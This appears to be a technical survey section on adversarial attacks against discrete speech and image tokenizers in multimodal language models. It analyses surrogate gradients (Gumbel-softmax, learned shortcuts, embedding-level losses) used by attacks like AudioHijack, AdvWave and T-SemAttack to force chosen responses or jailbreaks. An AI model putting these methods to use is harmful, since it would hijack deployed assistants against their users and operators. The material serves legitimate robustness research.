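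Sampling also has a drawback, because the attack now optimizes a randomized tokenizer. At $h = 0.3$, the expected loss is 0.68, while the deployed tokenizer outputs token 0 every time and has a loss of 1. The attacker would therefore see progress that does not exist on the deployed tokenizer. Raising $\beta$ narrows this difference but makes useful draws rare. At $\beta = 10$, token 1 comes up about once in 56 draws.

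### The estimator in AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues use straight-through Gumbel-softmax in AudioHijack, an attack that alters a recording so that an audio model gives a chosen response regardless of what the user asks. They reject plain gradient copying because the language model's embeddings and the encoder's features have different widths. For each frame, they measure the distance from the encoder's feature to every codeword, then convert these distances into weights for combining rows of the language model's embedding table. The forward pass uses one-hot weights.

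Their printed formula cannot run as written. It defines $\pi$ as the negative distance to a codeword and then takes $\log \pi$, the logarithm of a negative number. The denominator also adds up over the number of frames instead of the number of codewords. The slip probably comes from the formula of Jang and colleagues, where $\pi$ is a probability and its logarithm is the logit. The workable reading uses the negative distance as the logit:

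$$y_k = \frac{e^{(-\lVert h - c_k \rVert + \gamma_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{(-\lVert h - c_i \rVert + \gamma_i)/\tau}} .$$

Treating $\pi_k$ as a probability proportional to $e^{-\lVert h - c_k \rVert}$ gives the same formula, because the normalizing constant cancels. Chen and colleagues' next equation combines the table rows by summing over the $K$ codewords, which supports this reading. Anyone reproducing the attack can check this reading against the code in Zhejiang University's *Artifact of AudioHijack (IEEE S&P 2026)* (2026).

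The distance is not squared, so its derivative is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the codeword. A distant codeword therefore contributes no more to the gradient than a near one with the same weight. The numbers in the table above stay the same because the toy distances, 0.3 and 0.7, differ by 0.4, as do their squares.

Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 10. At that setting, the noise typically changes each weight in the backward pass by only about 13%, so the backward pass is close to a deterministic soft assignment with very broad weights. Any substantial benefit of sampling must come from the forward pass, where the temperature has no effect.

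How random the forward pass is depends on the distances in the codebook. Suppose the nearest codeword is closer than each of the others by a margin $d$. In the standard form of the method, the draw then gives the nearest codeword with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-d}} .$$

With 16,384 codewords, the margin has to be about 9.7 for the probability of drawing the nearest codeword to reach one half. If margins are typically smaller than that, most forward passes contain tokens that the real tokenizer would not output. If they are much larger, the draw almost always gives the nearest codeword, and the method becomes a deterministic soft assignment with a hard forward pass. Chen and colleagues say that the hard weights simulate real inference, which could also mean that they choose the nearest codeword without noise. The attack would then be nearly deterministic for any codebook.

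The attack ran for 3,000 steps on models that take discrete tokens and 2,000 on the others, with a batch size of 4. The update uses the sign of the gradient, so a high temperature does not shorten the steps. But the gradient through the tokenizer contains a factor of $1/\tau$, while the loss term that penalizes changes to the recording bypasses the tokenizer. The penalty therefore has relatively more influence at temperature 10 than at temperature 1.

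### Results by tokenizer

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 models. For each one, they optimized recordings for ten target responses and tested each recording with 100 user requests not used in the optimization. They counted a test as successful if the exact target text appeared in the model's output. The success rate averaged above 0.91 on the models other than SpeechGPT. On SpeechGPT, it was between 0.23 and 0.57, depending on the type of response.

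Nine of the 13 models take continuous features, so their results show nothing about the estimator. The remaining four use only two tokenizers between them, according to Zhejiang University:

| Model | Tokenizer | Codewords | Tokens per second | Other audio input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | mHuBERT with k-means | 1,000 | at most 50, with runs merged | none |
| GLM-4-Voice | GLM-4-Voice tokenizer | 16,384 | 12.5 | none |
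| VITA-Audio | GLM-4-Voice tokenizer | 16,384 | 12.5 | none |
| Kimi-Audio | GLM-4-Voice tokenizer | 16,384 | 12.5 | Whisper features |

The attacker also gets a true gradient through Kimi-Audio's Whisper features, and the attack might succeed through those features alone. The good results for sampling on purely discrete models therefore come from GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, two language models that use the same tokenizer.

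These results show that a codebook lookup on the index path does not by itself protect a model, but they don't establish that an attack needs Gumbel noise to get past it. Chen and colleagues did not compare their estimator with any other. Their ablation study varies how the attack handles different user requests, and it uses Voxtral-Mini, a continuous model that needs no surrogate. A deterministic soft assignment or a one-hot straight-through step might have worked as well on GLM-4-Voice, or better on SpeechGPT.

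### Does the size of the codebook explain SpeechGPT?

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop on SpeechGPT to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens. They argue that the other discrete models, with more than 16,300 tokens, allow finer adjustments. This explanation is plausible for a single frame. With fewer codewords in the same space, cells are larger, so an embedding usually has to move further to change its token. The attacker also has fewer tokens to choose from.

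However, SpeechGPT's search space may not be smaller than GLM-4-Voice's over a whole recording. The attack used 15-second recordings. GLM-4-Voice turns each one into about 188 tokens of 14 bits, or about 2,625 bits. SpeechGPT's tokenizer produces up to 750 units of about 10 bits, or roughly 7,500 bits. Merging repeated units lowers that total, but it stays above GLM-4-Voice's as long as at least 18 units per second remain. If codebook size is the cause, the coarseness of each step is a more likely reason than the number of possible sequences.

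The two tokenizers also differ in several other ways that could explain the result:

- SpeechGPT merges runs of identical units, and the surrogate gradient leaves out the resulting shifts in later tokens.
- Developers trained GLM-4-Voice's encoder for speech recognition and SpeechGPT's on unlabelled speech, so the two may differ in how far a small change in the sound moves the embedding.
- The same temperature and noise apply to both codebooks, although their distances may have different scales. The surrogate itself could be worse for SpeechGPT.
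- The language models differ as well. SpeechGPT is the oldest of the three purely discrete models, and it may be harder to make it produce an exact sentence under varying requests. Each model also generated text with its own default settings, which affect how often an exact match occurs.

An evaluator could isolate the effect of codebook size by shrinking GLM-4-Voice's codebook. The evaluator would group the 16,384 codewords into 1,000 clusters, keep one codeword from each, and let the tokenizer choose only among those. The language model already has an embedding for every remaining token, so it needs no retraining. The evaluator would then run the same attack at several sizes between 1,000 and 16,384, adjusting $\beta$ so that the nearest codeword is sampled equally often at each size. A small codebook is enough to explain SpeechGPT's lower success rate if success on GLM-4-Voice falls to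 the same level while the model still understands ordinary speech, but not if success stays high.

The restricted model may understand ordinary speech less well, which would make a falling success rate ambiguous. Fitting k-means codebooks of different sizes to the same mHuBERT features would avoid that problem, but each codebook would need its own language model, trained on the same data.

### Other attacks on discrete speech models

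AudioHijack appears to be the only published attack on a speech tokenizer that uses Gumbel-softmax. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) instead avoids gradients through SpeechGPT's tokenizer by searching greedily for tokens to append to the input and then turning the tokens back into audio. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) targets the representations before the codebook. SoftVQ-PGD, the attack on residual codecs in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, uses soft codebooks without noise.

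The published evidence on attacking models with several codebooks comes from attacks that use straight-through gradients. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) attacked an agent modelled on Moshi, with eight codebooks of 2,048 entries. They ran 1,000 iterations from each of five starting points, and the agent gave the attacker's chosen response in 91.7% of trials at the largest allowed perturbation. They do not explain how the gradient gets from the language model's table to the embedding. On the index path, this requires one-hot vectors or an equivalent. The result suggests that an attack on a residual tokenizer can succeed without sampling, although they did not compare it with a sampled attack.

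Sampling would also be harder to use there, because each draw in a residual chain determines the residual that the next codebook receives, so one unusual draw disturbs the later tokens of the frame. If each draw has a 90% chance of matching the deployed tokenizer's token, all the tokens in a frame match 43% of the time with eight codebooks and 3% of the time with 32.

Errors also accumulate over the length of a recording. Suppose each draw has a 99% chance of matching. A 15-second recording has about 188 tokens in GLM-4-Voice, so the whole sequence matches in 15% of forward passes. Moshi's eight codebooks give 1,500 tokens for the same recording, so the language model almost always receives a different sequence from the one the finished recording will produce.

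The value of $\beta$ also has to fit each codebook, because distances usually shrink along an RVQ chain while the Gumbel noise stays the same size. With one value for the whole chain, the early tokens could be almost fixed while the late ones are almost random. An attacker would need a larger $\beta$ at the later levels, chosen by measuring distances on ordinary speech.

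## Learned stand-ins and the gap between relaxed and real tokenizers

Soft assignment and Gumbel-softmax get their gradients from a fixed formula based on the distances between an embedding and the codewords. An attacker can instead train a small differentiable network to imitate the lookup, then backpropagate through that network. To collect training data, the attacker runs ordinary recordings through the tokenizer and stores each pre-quantization embedding $h$ with its token $k(h)$.

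Rando and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 and called the network a tokenizer shortcut. They attacked Chameleon, a Meta model that takes images and text as one sequence of tokens. Its language model receives only the index of each image token, so the attack faced the same obstacle as an attack on the index path of a speech model.

### Two forms of the shortcut

The first form of the shortcut maps a pre-quantization embedding to a model embedding, $N(h) \approx E_{k(h)}$, where $E_j$ is row $j$ of the language model's embedding table. The second form maps the pre-quantization embedding to a probability $p_j(h)$ for each token $j$, and the language model receives the mixture $\sum_j p_j(h)\,E_j$. Both forms work even though the two embedding spaces differ in width, because a network can have any number of outputs.

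A learned stand-in gives the attack a useful gradient only because it smooths the jumps between the tokenizer's cells. A stand-in that copied the codebook lookup exactly would be constant within each cell, so its gradient there would be zero.

The second form is closely related to soft assignment. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\lVert h - c_j \rVert^2 = 2\,h \cdot c_j - \lVert c_j \rVert^2 - \lVert h \rVert^2 .$$

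The last term is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. Soft assignment is therefore a single linear layer followed by a softmax, with weights $2c_j/\tau$ and biases $-\lVert c_j \rVert^2/\tau$. For a plain codebook, an attacker can compute these weights and biases without training.

This also explains why the second form needed a softmax temperature of 6. Even a linear layer can assign every embedding to the right token, so training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps enlarging the layer's weights to make correct predictions more confident. Larger weights have the same effect as a lower $\tau$, pushing the output toward a one-hot vector and making the gradient vanish. Dividing the scores by 6 before the softmax partly reverses this. For example, if one token leads its only rival by a score of 12, the rival's mixture weight is about 0.000006. At temperature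 6, it is 0.12, and its derivative with respect to the lead is almost 3,000 times larger. However, the higher temperature also makes the mixture blurrier and less like the single token that the real tokenizer would output.

### Success after restoring the real tokenizer

Rando and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the image got the model to answer a request it should have refused. They first measured success with the shortcut still in the forward pass, then put the real tokenizer back and tested again.

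| Output of the shortcut | Success with the shortcut | Success with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Model embedding | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Distribution over tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |

With the shortcut in place, the two forms appear equally effective. With the real tokenizer, the first form's success rate falls to 0.0%, and the second loses about a third of its success. This loss is called the relaxation gap. The 0.0% result does not show that Chameleon's tokenizer is robust, because attacks using the second form succeeded against the same model in almost half of all cases.

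The output of the first form can lie far from every row of the table, so the attack can find a point that makes the language model behave as the attacker wants but that the real tokenizer cannot produce. The second form can only produce mixtures of real rows.

The toy case shows the same failure. Suppose a crude stand-in of the first kind returns $h$ itself. At $h = 0.3$ the slope of the loss is $+0.32$, so descent lowers $h$ past 0. At $h = -1$ the stand-in's loss is $-3.8$, far below that of any real token. The real tokenizer still outputs token 0 there, with a loss of 1, so the attack has gained nothing. The output of a stand-in of the second kind stays between 0 and 1, where the lowest possible loss is 0.2, at token 1.

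In this example no mixture is better than the best token, because the loss curve bends downwards everywhere. A language model's loss curve need not have this shape, so some mixtures may work better than any single token. This probably accounts for much of the drop from 71.3% to 47.5%.

Attacks on text models have the same problem when they optimize free embeddings. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimizes an embedding and then replaces it with the nearest sequence of real tokens. The replacement is often so far from the optimized embedding that the attack's loss rises sharply.

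An attack can also fail because of poor optimization on the relaxed model itself. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) distinguishes the two causes for networks built from logic gates, which train with blended gates and then keep the most likely gate in each blend. It calls the shortfall within the relaxed model the training gap and the change on conversion the discretization gap, which corresponds to the relaxation gap of an attack. Conversion can raise or lower the loss. In the toy case with soft assignment at temperature 1, the real loss was lower than the relaxed loss.

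Testing each perturbation on both the relaxed and real tokenizers can show whether an attack fails because of poor optimization or because of the gap between the two. For Chameleon, attacks succeed at least 70% of the time with either shortcut, so poor optimization is not the main problem. Prescott and colleagues report word error rates only for the hard codec, so the size of SoftVQ-PGD's relaxation gap is unknown.

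### Hard forward pass, soft backward pass

One remedy is to use the real lookup in the forward pass and the stand-in only for the gradient, as BPDA does. AudioHijack also uses a hard forward pass. If the forward pass contains no random draws, the attacker optimizes the deployed system's own loss, so there is no relaxation gap.

In *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), a system that turns human movement into tokens for a language model, removing the straight-through step from training raised the final reconstruction loss from 0.3589 to 0.9908 and left 323 of 512 codes unused. The step's benefit may be smaller or larger in an attack, where only the input can change.

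A hard forward pass removes the gap between the relaxed and real tokenizers, but it makes the gradient biased and may leave the attack stuck. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) explains that the backward pass differentiates a different computation from the one the forward pass carried out. In the toy case, this bias sends the attack away from token 1 at every temperature.

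Random sampling can help with both problems. *Mind the Gap* (2025), another study of logic-gate networks, combines a hard forward pass with Gumbel noise and argues that the noise steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, where switching to hard gates does less damage. The equivalent for an attack would be a perturbation that still works when a few tokens change, but finding one is likely to take more iterations.

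### Lowering the temperature

The second remedy keeps the soft forward pass but gradually sharpens it, as SoftVQ-PGD does. Early gradients can then depend on several codewords, and the relaxed tokenizer ends up close to the real one.

Gradual cooling requires tuning and leaves some gap between the relaxed and real losses. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) found that Gumbel-softmax trained reliably with gradual cooling, but only with a carefully chosen schedule. The gap also depends on the final temperature. If the toy attack ends at temperature 0.1 with the embedding at 0.6, token 0 still has 12% of the weight, and the relaxed loss is 0.59 while the real loss is 0.2.

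Attacks on text models can limit the blending directly because they optimize the token weights. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) restricts the Gini index of the token weights at each position, $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even split between two. In one example, the method narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) instead adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position.

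A speech attacker cannot set the weights freely, because they depend on $h$, but could add the same penalty. With soft assignment and nearest codeword $c_k$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_h\left(-\log s_k\right) = -\frac{2}{\tau}\,(c_k - \tilde q).$$

Gradient descent then moves the embedding away from the blend and towards its current codeword. This reduces the gap but makes further token flips harder, so the penalty makes sense only late in the attack.

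### Keeping the best iterate

The third remedy changes which perturbation the attacker keeps and leaves the gradient unchanged. After every step, Geisler and colleagues replace each mixture with its most heavily weighted token, compute the loss on the resulting text and save the best result so far. If the attack makes no progress for a while, it restarts from the saved result.

The check requires one extra forward pass per step. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the check adds about a third to the running time, or about 3% if the attacker runs it only every tenth step. With a deterministic hard forward pass, the check adds no computation because the attack already computes the real loss.

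On the language model Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues reached a success rate of 87% within 60 seconds, compared with 40% for an earlier attack based on Gumbel-softmax. They credit most of the improvement to how they relax the tokens, but did not test the attack without the selection step. Selection only helps if the attack produces a successful input at some point, and they note that finding a better discrete text can take many iterations.

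To do this check for speech, an attacker has to run the perturbed waveform through the complete tokenizer. Picking the largest weight at each stage of a relaxed RVQ chain is not enough, because the later stages receive the wrong residuals, as in the two-stage toy case. For SpeechGPT, the check must also include merging repeated units.

The attacker also has to choose which loss to use when comparing perturbations. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared distances measured before and after quantization, with APGD using the loss value to decide which perturbation to keep. The distance between embeddings before quantization gave the strongest attack in nearly all cases. So when the loss is only a distance, measuring it after the real quantizer is not necessarily better. If the attacker has enough compute to run the whole model, the model's own loss on the real tokens is the safer criterion.

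An attack could combine the three remedies by starting with a soft forward pass at high temperature, switching to a hard one once the temperature is low, and saving the best result on the real tokenizer throughout.

### Learned networks against simpler surrogates

A trained network is not necessarily a better surrogate than the identity function. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to an image before classification. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

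| Gradient through the transformations | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks (identity for a few) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, otherwise trained networks | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained networks did worse than the identity in both settings. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate cropping, which moves pixels much further. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The networks were trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones during the attack. Finally, one bad approximation in a series can spoil the whole gradient.

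A codebook lookup is easier to imitate because it handles each frame separately. The mismatch in training data remains, though, because an attack pushes embeddings into regions that are rare in ordinary speech. An attacker could reduce it by adding embeddings from earlier attack steps to the training set. The results also support imitating only the lookup, because the encoder has exact derivatives that would be lost if a network replaced it too.

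Later attacks on image tokenizers have gone back to simpler surrogates. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a straight-through estimator. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) used one too, in tests of six defences. Several of the defences failed against attacks adapted to them.

### Learned stand-ins for speech

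No published attack on a speech tokenizer appears to use a learned stand-in, though researchers have built similar networks for other purposes. *AdvWave* (2024), which attacks speech models such as SpeechGPT, splits the optimization into two phases so that it doesn't need a gradient through the k-means lookup.

The closest match to the second form of the shortcut comes from voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Van Niekerk, Carbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Discrete and Soft Speech Units for Improved Voice Conversion*, trained HuBERT to predict a probability for each of 100 k-means units. They wanted to keep information that choosing a single unit discards, such as the difference between "fin" and "thin" when a sound is ambiguous. A speech recognizer got 2.6% of words wrong in speech converted with these soft units, compared with 5.4%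 with hard units.

That improvement matters to an attacker because it comes from information that the soft units carry and the hard tokens lack. A perturbation could rely on this information and fail on the real tokenizer. Van Niekerk and colleagues also retrained HuBERT, so gradients through their network come from a different encoder than the one that produces the hard units. To avoid this mismatch, an attacker would have to freeze the encoder and train only the final layers.

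Differentiable k-means changes the tokenizer instead of imitating it. In *Differentiable K-means for Fully-optimized Discrete Token-based ASR*, Onda, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2025) replaced the lookup with Gumbel-softmax sampling based on squared distances. They trained the speech encoder, cluster centres and recognizer together, lowering the temperature from 2.0 during training. With 100 clusters, the word error rate on clean speech fell from 7.6% to 5.4%. It fell only to 7.3% with the encoder frozen, so most of the benefit came from adapting the encoder, which an attacker cannot do.

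It is unclear whether such tokenizers are easier to attack. With 100 clusters, the average distance between embeddings and their cluster centres, relative to the length of the embeddings, rose from 0.616 to 0.801, which may put more embeddings near a cell boundary. But the tokens also became more stable across speakers, with the average difference between token sequences for the same sentence falling from 42.2% to 28.8%. Onda and colleagues measured natural variation, which may be a poor guide to adversarial changes. An attacker could at least reuse the relaxation from training, whose scale already suits the codebook.

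Three later papers also use differentiable k-means. *Phonological Tokenizer* (2026) uses it in a tokenizer that adds intonation and rhythm to phonetic tokens. *Advanced Modeling of Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit with L1-L2 Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses it to recognize speech with foreign accents, and *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) uses it to recognize impaired speech. All three train tokenizers and do not attack them.

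A learned stand-in would probably add little for a single codebook, where soft assignment already gives the second form of the shortcut without training. It would be more useful for RVQ, because a network could predict the token at every level directly from $h$, using the real tokens as training targets, and avoid the wrong residuals that blended codewords create. The first levels should be easy to learn, but the later ones would be much harder because each further codebook divides the embedding space into many more cells. A small network would probably return a nearly uniform distribution at those later levels.

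## Attacking the embeddings before the codebook

The surrogates described so far all supply a derivative for the codebook lookup. An attacker can also leave the lookup out of the optimization and define the loss on the pre-quantization embeddings. The encoder is an ordinary network, so for any smooth loss $\ell$ on its output $h$, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is exact:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \ell = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h\, \ell .$$

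Attacking the embeddings changes tokens as a side effect, when an embedding crosses the boundary between codebook cells. The attacker doesn't have to run the downstream model, and some versions of the attack don't need the codebook either. But the attacker has to decide in advance where the embeddings should go, because the loss no longer measures that model's behavior.

### Pushing away from the clean embedding

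The simplest objective makes the embeddings as different as possible from those of the unmodified recording. Bhagwatkar and colleagues use it against image tokenizers, where it maximizes the squared distance summed over all positions in the image. For the frames $t$ of a recording, it is

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_t \lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_t(x) \rVert^2 .$$

If $J_E$ is the encoder's matrix of derivatives, the gradient of this sum is $2J_E^{\top}\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big)$. It is zero at $\delta = 0$, so the attack has to start from random noise. For small perturbations the gradient is roughly $2J_E^{\top}J_E\,\delta$, so each step adds most to the part of $\delta$ that the encoder amplifies most, and after enough steps that part dominates. This holds only approximately for PGD with sign updates.

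The direction that the encoder amplifies most has no particular relation to the cell walls. In the toy case, the clean embedding is 0.3 and the wall is at 0.5. If the starting noise moves the embedding to 0.35, the attack keeps raising it until it reaches token 1. If the noise moves it to 0.25, the attack keeps lowering it, and the token stays 0 however far it goes. A real codebook has walls in most directions, so a long push usually changes the token, but the attacker can't choose which token replaces it.

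Some attacks minimize the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings. This loss depends only on the embeddings' directions, not their lengths. A plain codebook assigns tokens by distance, however, so a change in length alone can flip a token, and a small change in direction may flip none.

### Pulling toward a chosen recording

The attacker can also pick a second recording $x'$ and minimize $\sum_t \lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_t(x') \rVert^2$. If the embedding of $x'$ in some frame lies at a distance $m$ from the nearest boundary of its codebook cell, a perturbed embedding less than $m$ away from it falls in the same cell and gets the same token. When this holds in every frame, the model receives exactly the tokens of $x'$. In an RVQ tokenizer, each further codebook adds more boundaries, so the later tokens need a much closer match than the first.

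Bhagwatkar and colleagues used this objective to attack a language model that takes image input through UniTok, which has eight codebooks. They ran the attack for 2,000 iterations with a bound of 4/255, without using the language model. In the examples they show, the model then captioned the chosen image instead of the one it had received.

In a related classification experiment, the tokens of attacked images were decoded back into pictures. When the attack pulled an image toward a chosen target image, the decoded picture contained visible elements of the target, and the classifier misread it too. An end-to-end attack on the classifier also changed its answer for the attacked image, but the decoded picture still looked like the original and the classifier read it correctly. Matching a whole recording is therefore likely to use more of the allowed perturbation than changing the model's answer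 requires.

For speech, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, optimized a single perturbation that works on many recordings. They synthesized speech containing the target phrase and computed its embeddings with the Whisper encoder of Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model. They then trained the perturbation for 30,000 iterations with a bound of 0.02, maximizing the cosine similarity in each frame between the perturbed recordings' embeddings and the target embeddings. Roh and colleagues classify this as an attack on the encoder's internal states that requires modifying the deployed model, but Ziv and colleagues add the perturbation to the waveform.

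Across three test sets with new speakers, the model's transcription matched the phrase in 72.8% to 92.6% of cases on average, depending on the phrase. The lowest figure is for a wake phrase containing the model's name, where other spellings of the name also counted as matches. The other phrases had to match exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. Random noise with the same bound never produced a match. The experiment shows that a loss on the encoder alone can control what a language model outputs. It does not test whether the embeddings would have crossed the right boundaries between codebook cells, because Qwen2-Audio has no codebook between its encoder and its language model.

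### Pulling toward a chosen codeword

If the attacker already knows which tokens the model should receive, the target can be a codeword instead of another embedding. *AdvWave* does this for SpeechGPT's k-means tokenizer. Its target tokens come from a separate search. To fit the waveform to them, it uses a margin loss. If $k$ is the wanted token in a frame, the loss for that frame is

$$\ell(h) = \max\!\Big(\lVert h - c_k \rVert^2 - \min_{j \ne k} \lVert h - c_j \rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\Big).$$

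The printed formula has a maximum over the rival codewords where this one has a minimum. The maximum is probably a misprint, because with it the loss could reach zero once $h$ was closer to $c_k$ than to the farthest codeword, even if the tokenizer still chose another token.

The loss is zero only when $h$ is on $c_k$'s side of the boundary with each rival codeword and at least $\alpha/(2D)$ from that boundary, where $\alpha$ is the margin and $D$ is the distance between $c_k$ and the rival. While the loss is positive, its gradient with respect to $h$ is $2(c_j - c_k)$, where $c_j$ is the rival nearest to $h$. Gradient descent therefore moves $h$ perpendicular to the boundary between $c_j$ and $c_k$, which is the shortest path across it.

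Minimizing the squared distance to the codeword, $\lVert h - c_k \rVert^2$, also leads to the right cell, but it moves the embedding toward the codeword rather than the nearest part of the cell's boundary, and it continues to do so after the token has changed. *AdvWave* reports that the margin loss made optimization much easier than mean squared error did. This is probably because neighbouring frames share waveform samples. With the margin loss, frames that already have the right token contribute no gradient, so the remaining frames determine how the shared samples change.

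We can compare the objectives in the toy case at $h = 0.3$. The chosen recording in the second row has embedding 0.8, and the margin in the last row is 0.2.

| Objective | Loss to minimize | Gradient at 0.3 | What the attacker must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from the clean embedding | $-(h - 0.3)^2$ | 0 | nothing |
| Pull toward a recording | $(h - 0.8)^2$ | −1.0 | a recording |
| Pull toward codeword 1, squared | $(h - 1)^2$ | −1.4 | the token |
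| Pull toward codeword 1, margin | $\max(1.2 - 2h,\, 0)$ | −2.0 | the token |

All three pulls have the correct sign, unlike the $+2$ that straight-through copying gave at the same point. With the margin loss, the embedding stops at 0.6, safely inside the cell of token 1, while the squared loss would take it to 1. However, the attacker must already know that token 1 is the right target. These losses don't depend on $L(0) = 1$ or $L(1) = 0.2$, so they would lead to token 1 even if it made the attack worse.

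Soft assignment gives a smooth version of the margin loss. With the weights $s_j(h)$, the attacker can minimize $-\tau \log s_k(h)$, which is the temperature times the cross-entropy for the target token. As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes the margin loss with $\alpha = 0$. At higher temperatures, several nearby rival codewords contribute to the gradient. No blended codeword reaches the later layers, so the temperature only smooths the loss.

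Known targets also remove a difficulty with RVQ. If $k_1, k_2, \dots$ are the wanted tokens of a frame, the residual that the codebook at level $i$ should receive is

$$r_i = h - \sum_{l < i} c^{(l)}_{k_l} .$$

The subtracted codewords are constants, so every residual has derivative $I$ with respect to $h$. The attacker can sum one margin loss per level and get exact gradients from all of them, without having to choose between attached and detached residuals. When every level's loss is zero, the real tokenizer produces the target tokens, because each correct token leads to the correct residual for the next codebook. Some codeword sequences have no embedding that produces them, though, because the second codebook only receives residuals from within one cell of the first.

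For finite scalar quantization, the attacker only needs each coordinate to lie on the correct side of the relevant half-integer boundaries. For SpeechGPT, if the target is given in merged units, the attacker must also choose how many frames each unit lasts so that every frame has a target codeword.

### T-SemAttack

The largest test of a push objective on speech is T-SemAttack, from *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*. Its loss adds up the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed representations in four branches:

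- S3Tokenizer, the tokenizer of the speech-synthesis system CosyVoice
- HuBERT
- the encoder of Whisper
- mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a fixed summary of the sound's spectrum

Further terms penalize loud or audible changes. The attack runs for 500 steps with a bound of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale where the waveform runs from −1 to 1. The perturbation is easy to hear. In a test with 20 listeners, the attacked recordings scored an average of 3.01 out of 5 for sound quality.

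T-SemAttack changed 99.88% of S3Tokenizer's tokens, while random noise of the same energy changed 56.12%. S3Tokenizer is one of the four branches, so the attack was direct and the result does not measure transfer to an unknown tokenizer. The noise result also shows that the tokens are fragile, although changed tokens are not necessarily harmful.

In S3Tokenizer, the perturbation grows before it reaches the codebook. It measures 15% of the signal in the waveform, 77% in the spectrogram and 152% in the encoder's output. By that point, the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings is about −0.25, so a typical embedding has turned by more than a right angle. Only an extremely coarse lookup would return the same codeword after such a change.

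Cosine values are hard to compare across encoders. The similarity fell to 0.079 in HuBERT's final layer but only to 0.854 in Whisper's, even though both models, when used as speech recognizers, had word error rates above 100% on the attacked recordings. Whisper's embeddings may share a large common component that keeps their cosine similarity high even when the informative part has changed. An unweighted sum of cosines may therefore favour some encoders over others.

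### A direction that several encoders share

The perturbation also works on recognizers outside the ensemble. On LibriTTS, a dataset of read English speech, it raised the word error rates of four such open-source recognizers from about 2% to between 27% and 64%, while random noise left them below 3%. The transfer is substantial but incomplete, since Whisper and HuBERT, which are in the ensemble, reached 111% and 157%.

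To find out why the attack transfers, *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* normalizes the gradients of the different encoders and uses singular value decomposition to extract the direction they have most in common. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along this direction alone gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with that direction removed. Much of the damage thus comes from a change to the waveform that disturbs several encoders at once. But HuBERT's gradient helped define the shared direction, so the same test on an encoder outside the ensemble would be stronger evidence.

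Transfer to other tokenizers is uneven. In the test below, a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, learned to recognize spoken commands from each tokenizer's representations of clean speech. The scores, out of 100, are for clean, noisy and attacked speech. All the tokenizers supplied embeddings from before the codebook, and StableToken also supplied its quantized vectors.

| Tokenizer | Codebooks | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
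|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken, before quantization | 1 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, after quantization | 1 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 8 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer | 9 | 54.1 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| SNAC | 4 | 28.3 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| DAC | 9 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| X-Codec 2 | 1 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 7.4 |

StableToken is designed to produce the same tokens when speech is noisy, and random noise has almost no effect on it. T-SemAttack, which did not use StableToken during optimization, lowers the score by 61.7 points before quantization and by 63.1 points after it, so the codebook neither removes the perturbation's effect nor adds much to it. This is the most direct evidence on speech that an attack on continuous representations still works after the codebook lookup, but it comes from one tokenizer and one task.

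The attack did much more damage than noise for only two tokenizers, StableToken and XY-Tokenizer. For SNAC and DAC, noise did more damage. Both scored low even on clean speech, so this small language model probably got little useful information from them. The optimized direction did affect DAC on a different measure. The intelligibility of its reconstructed speech, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.943 for clean recordings, 0.891 with noise and 0.830 with T-SemAttack.

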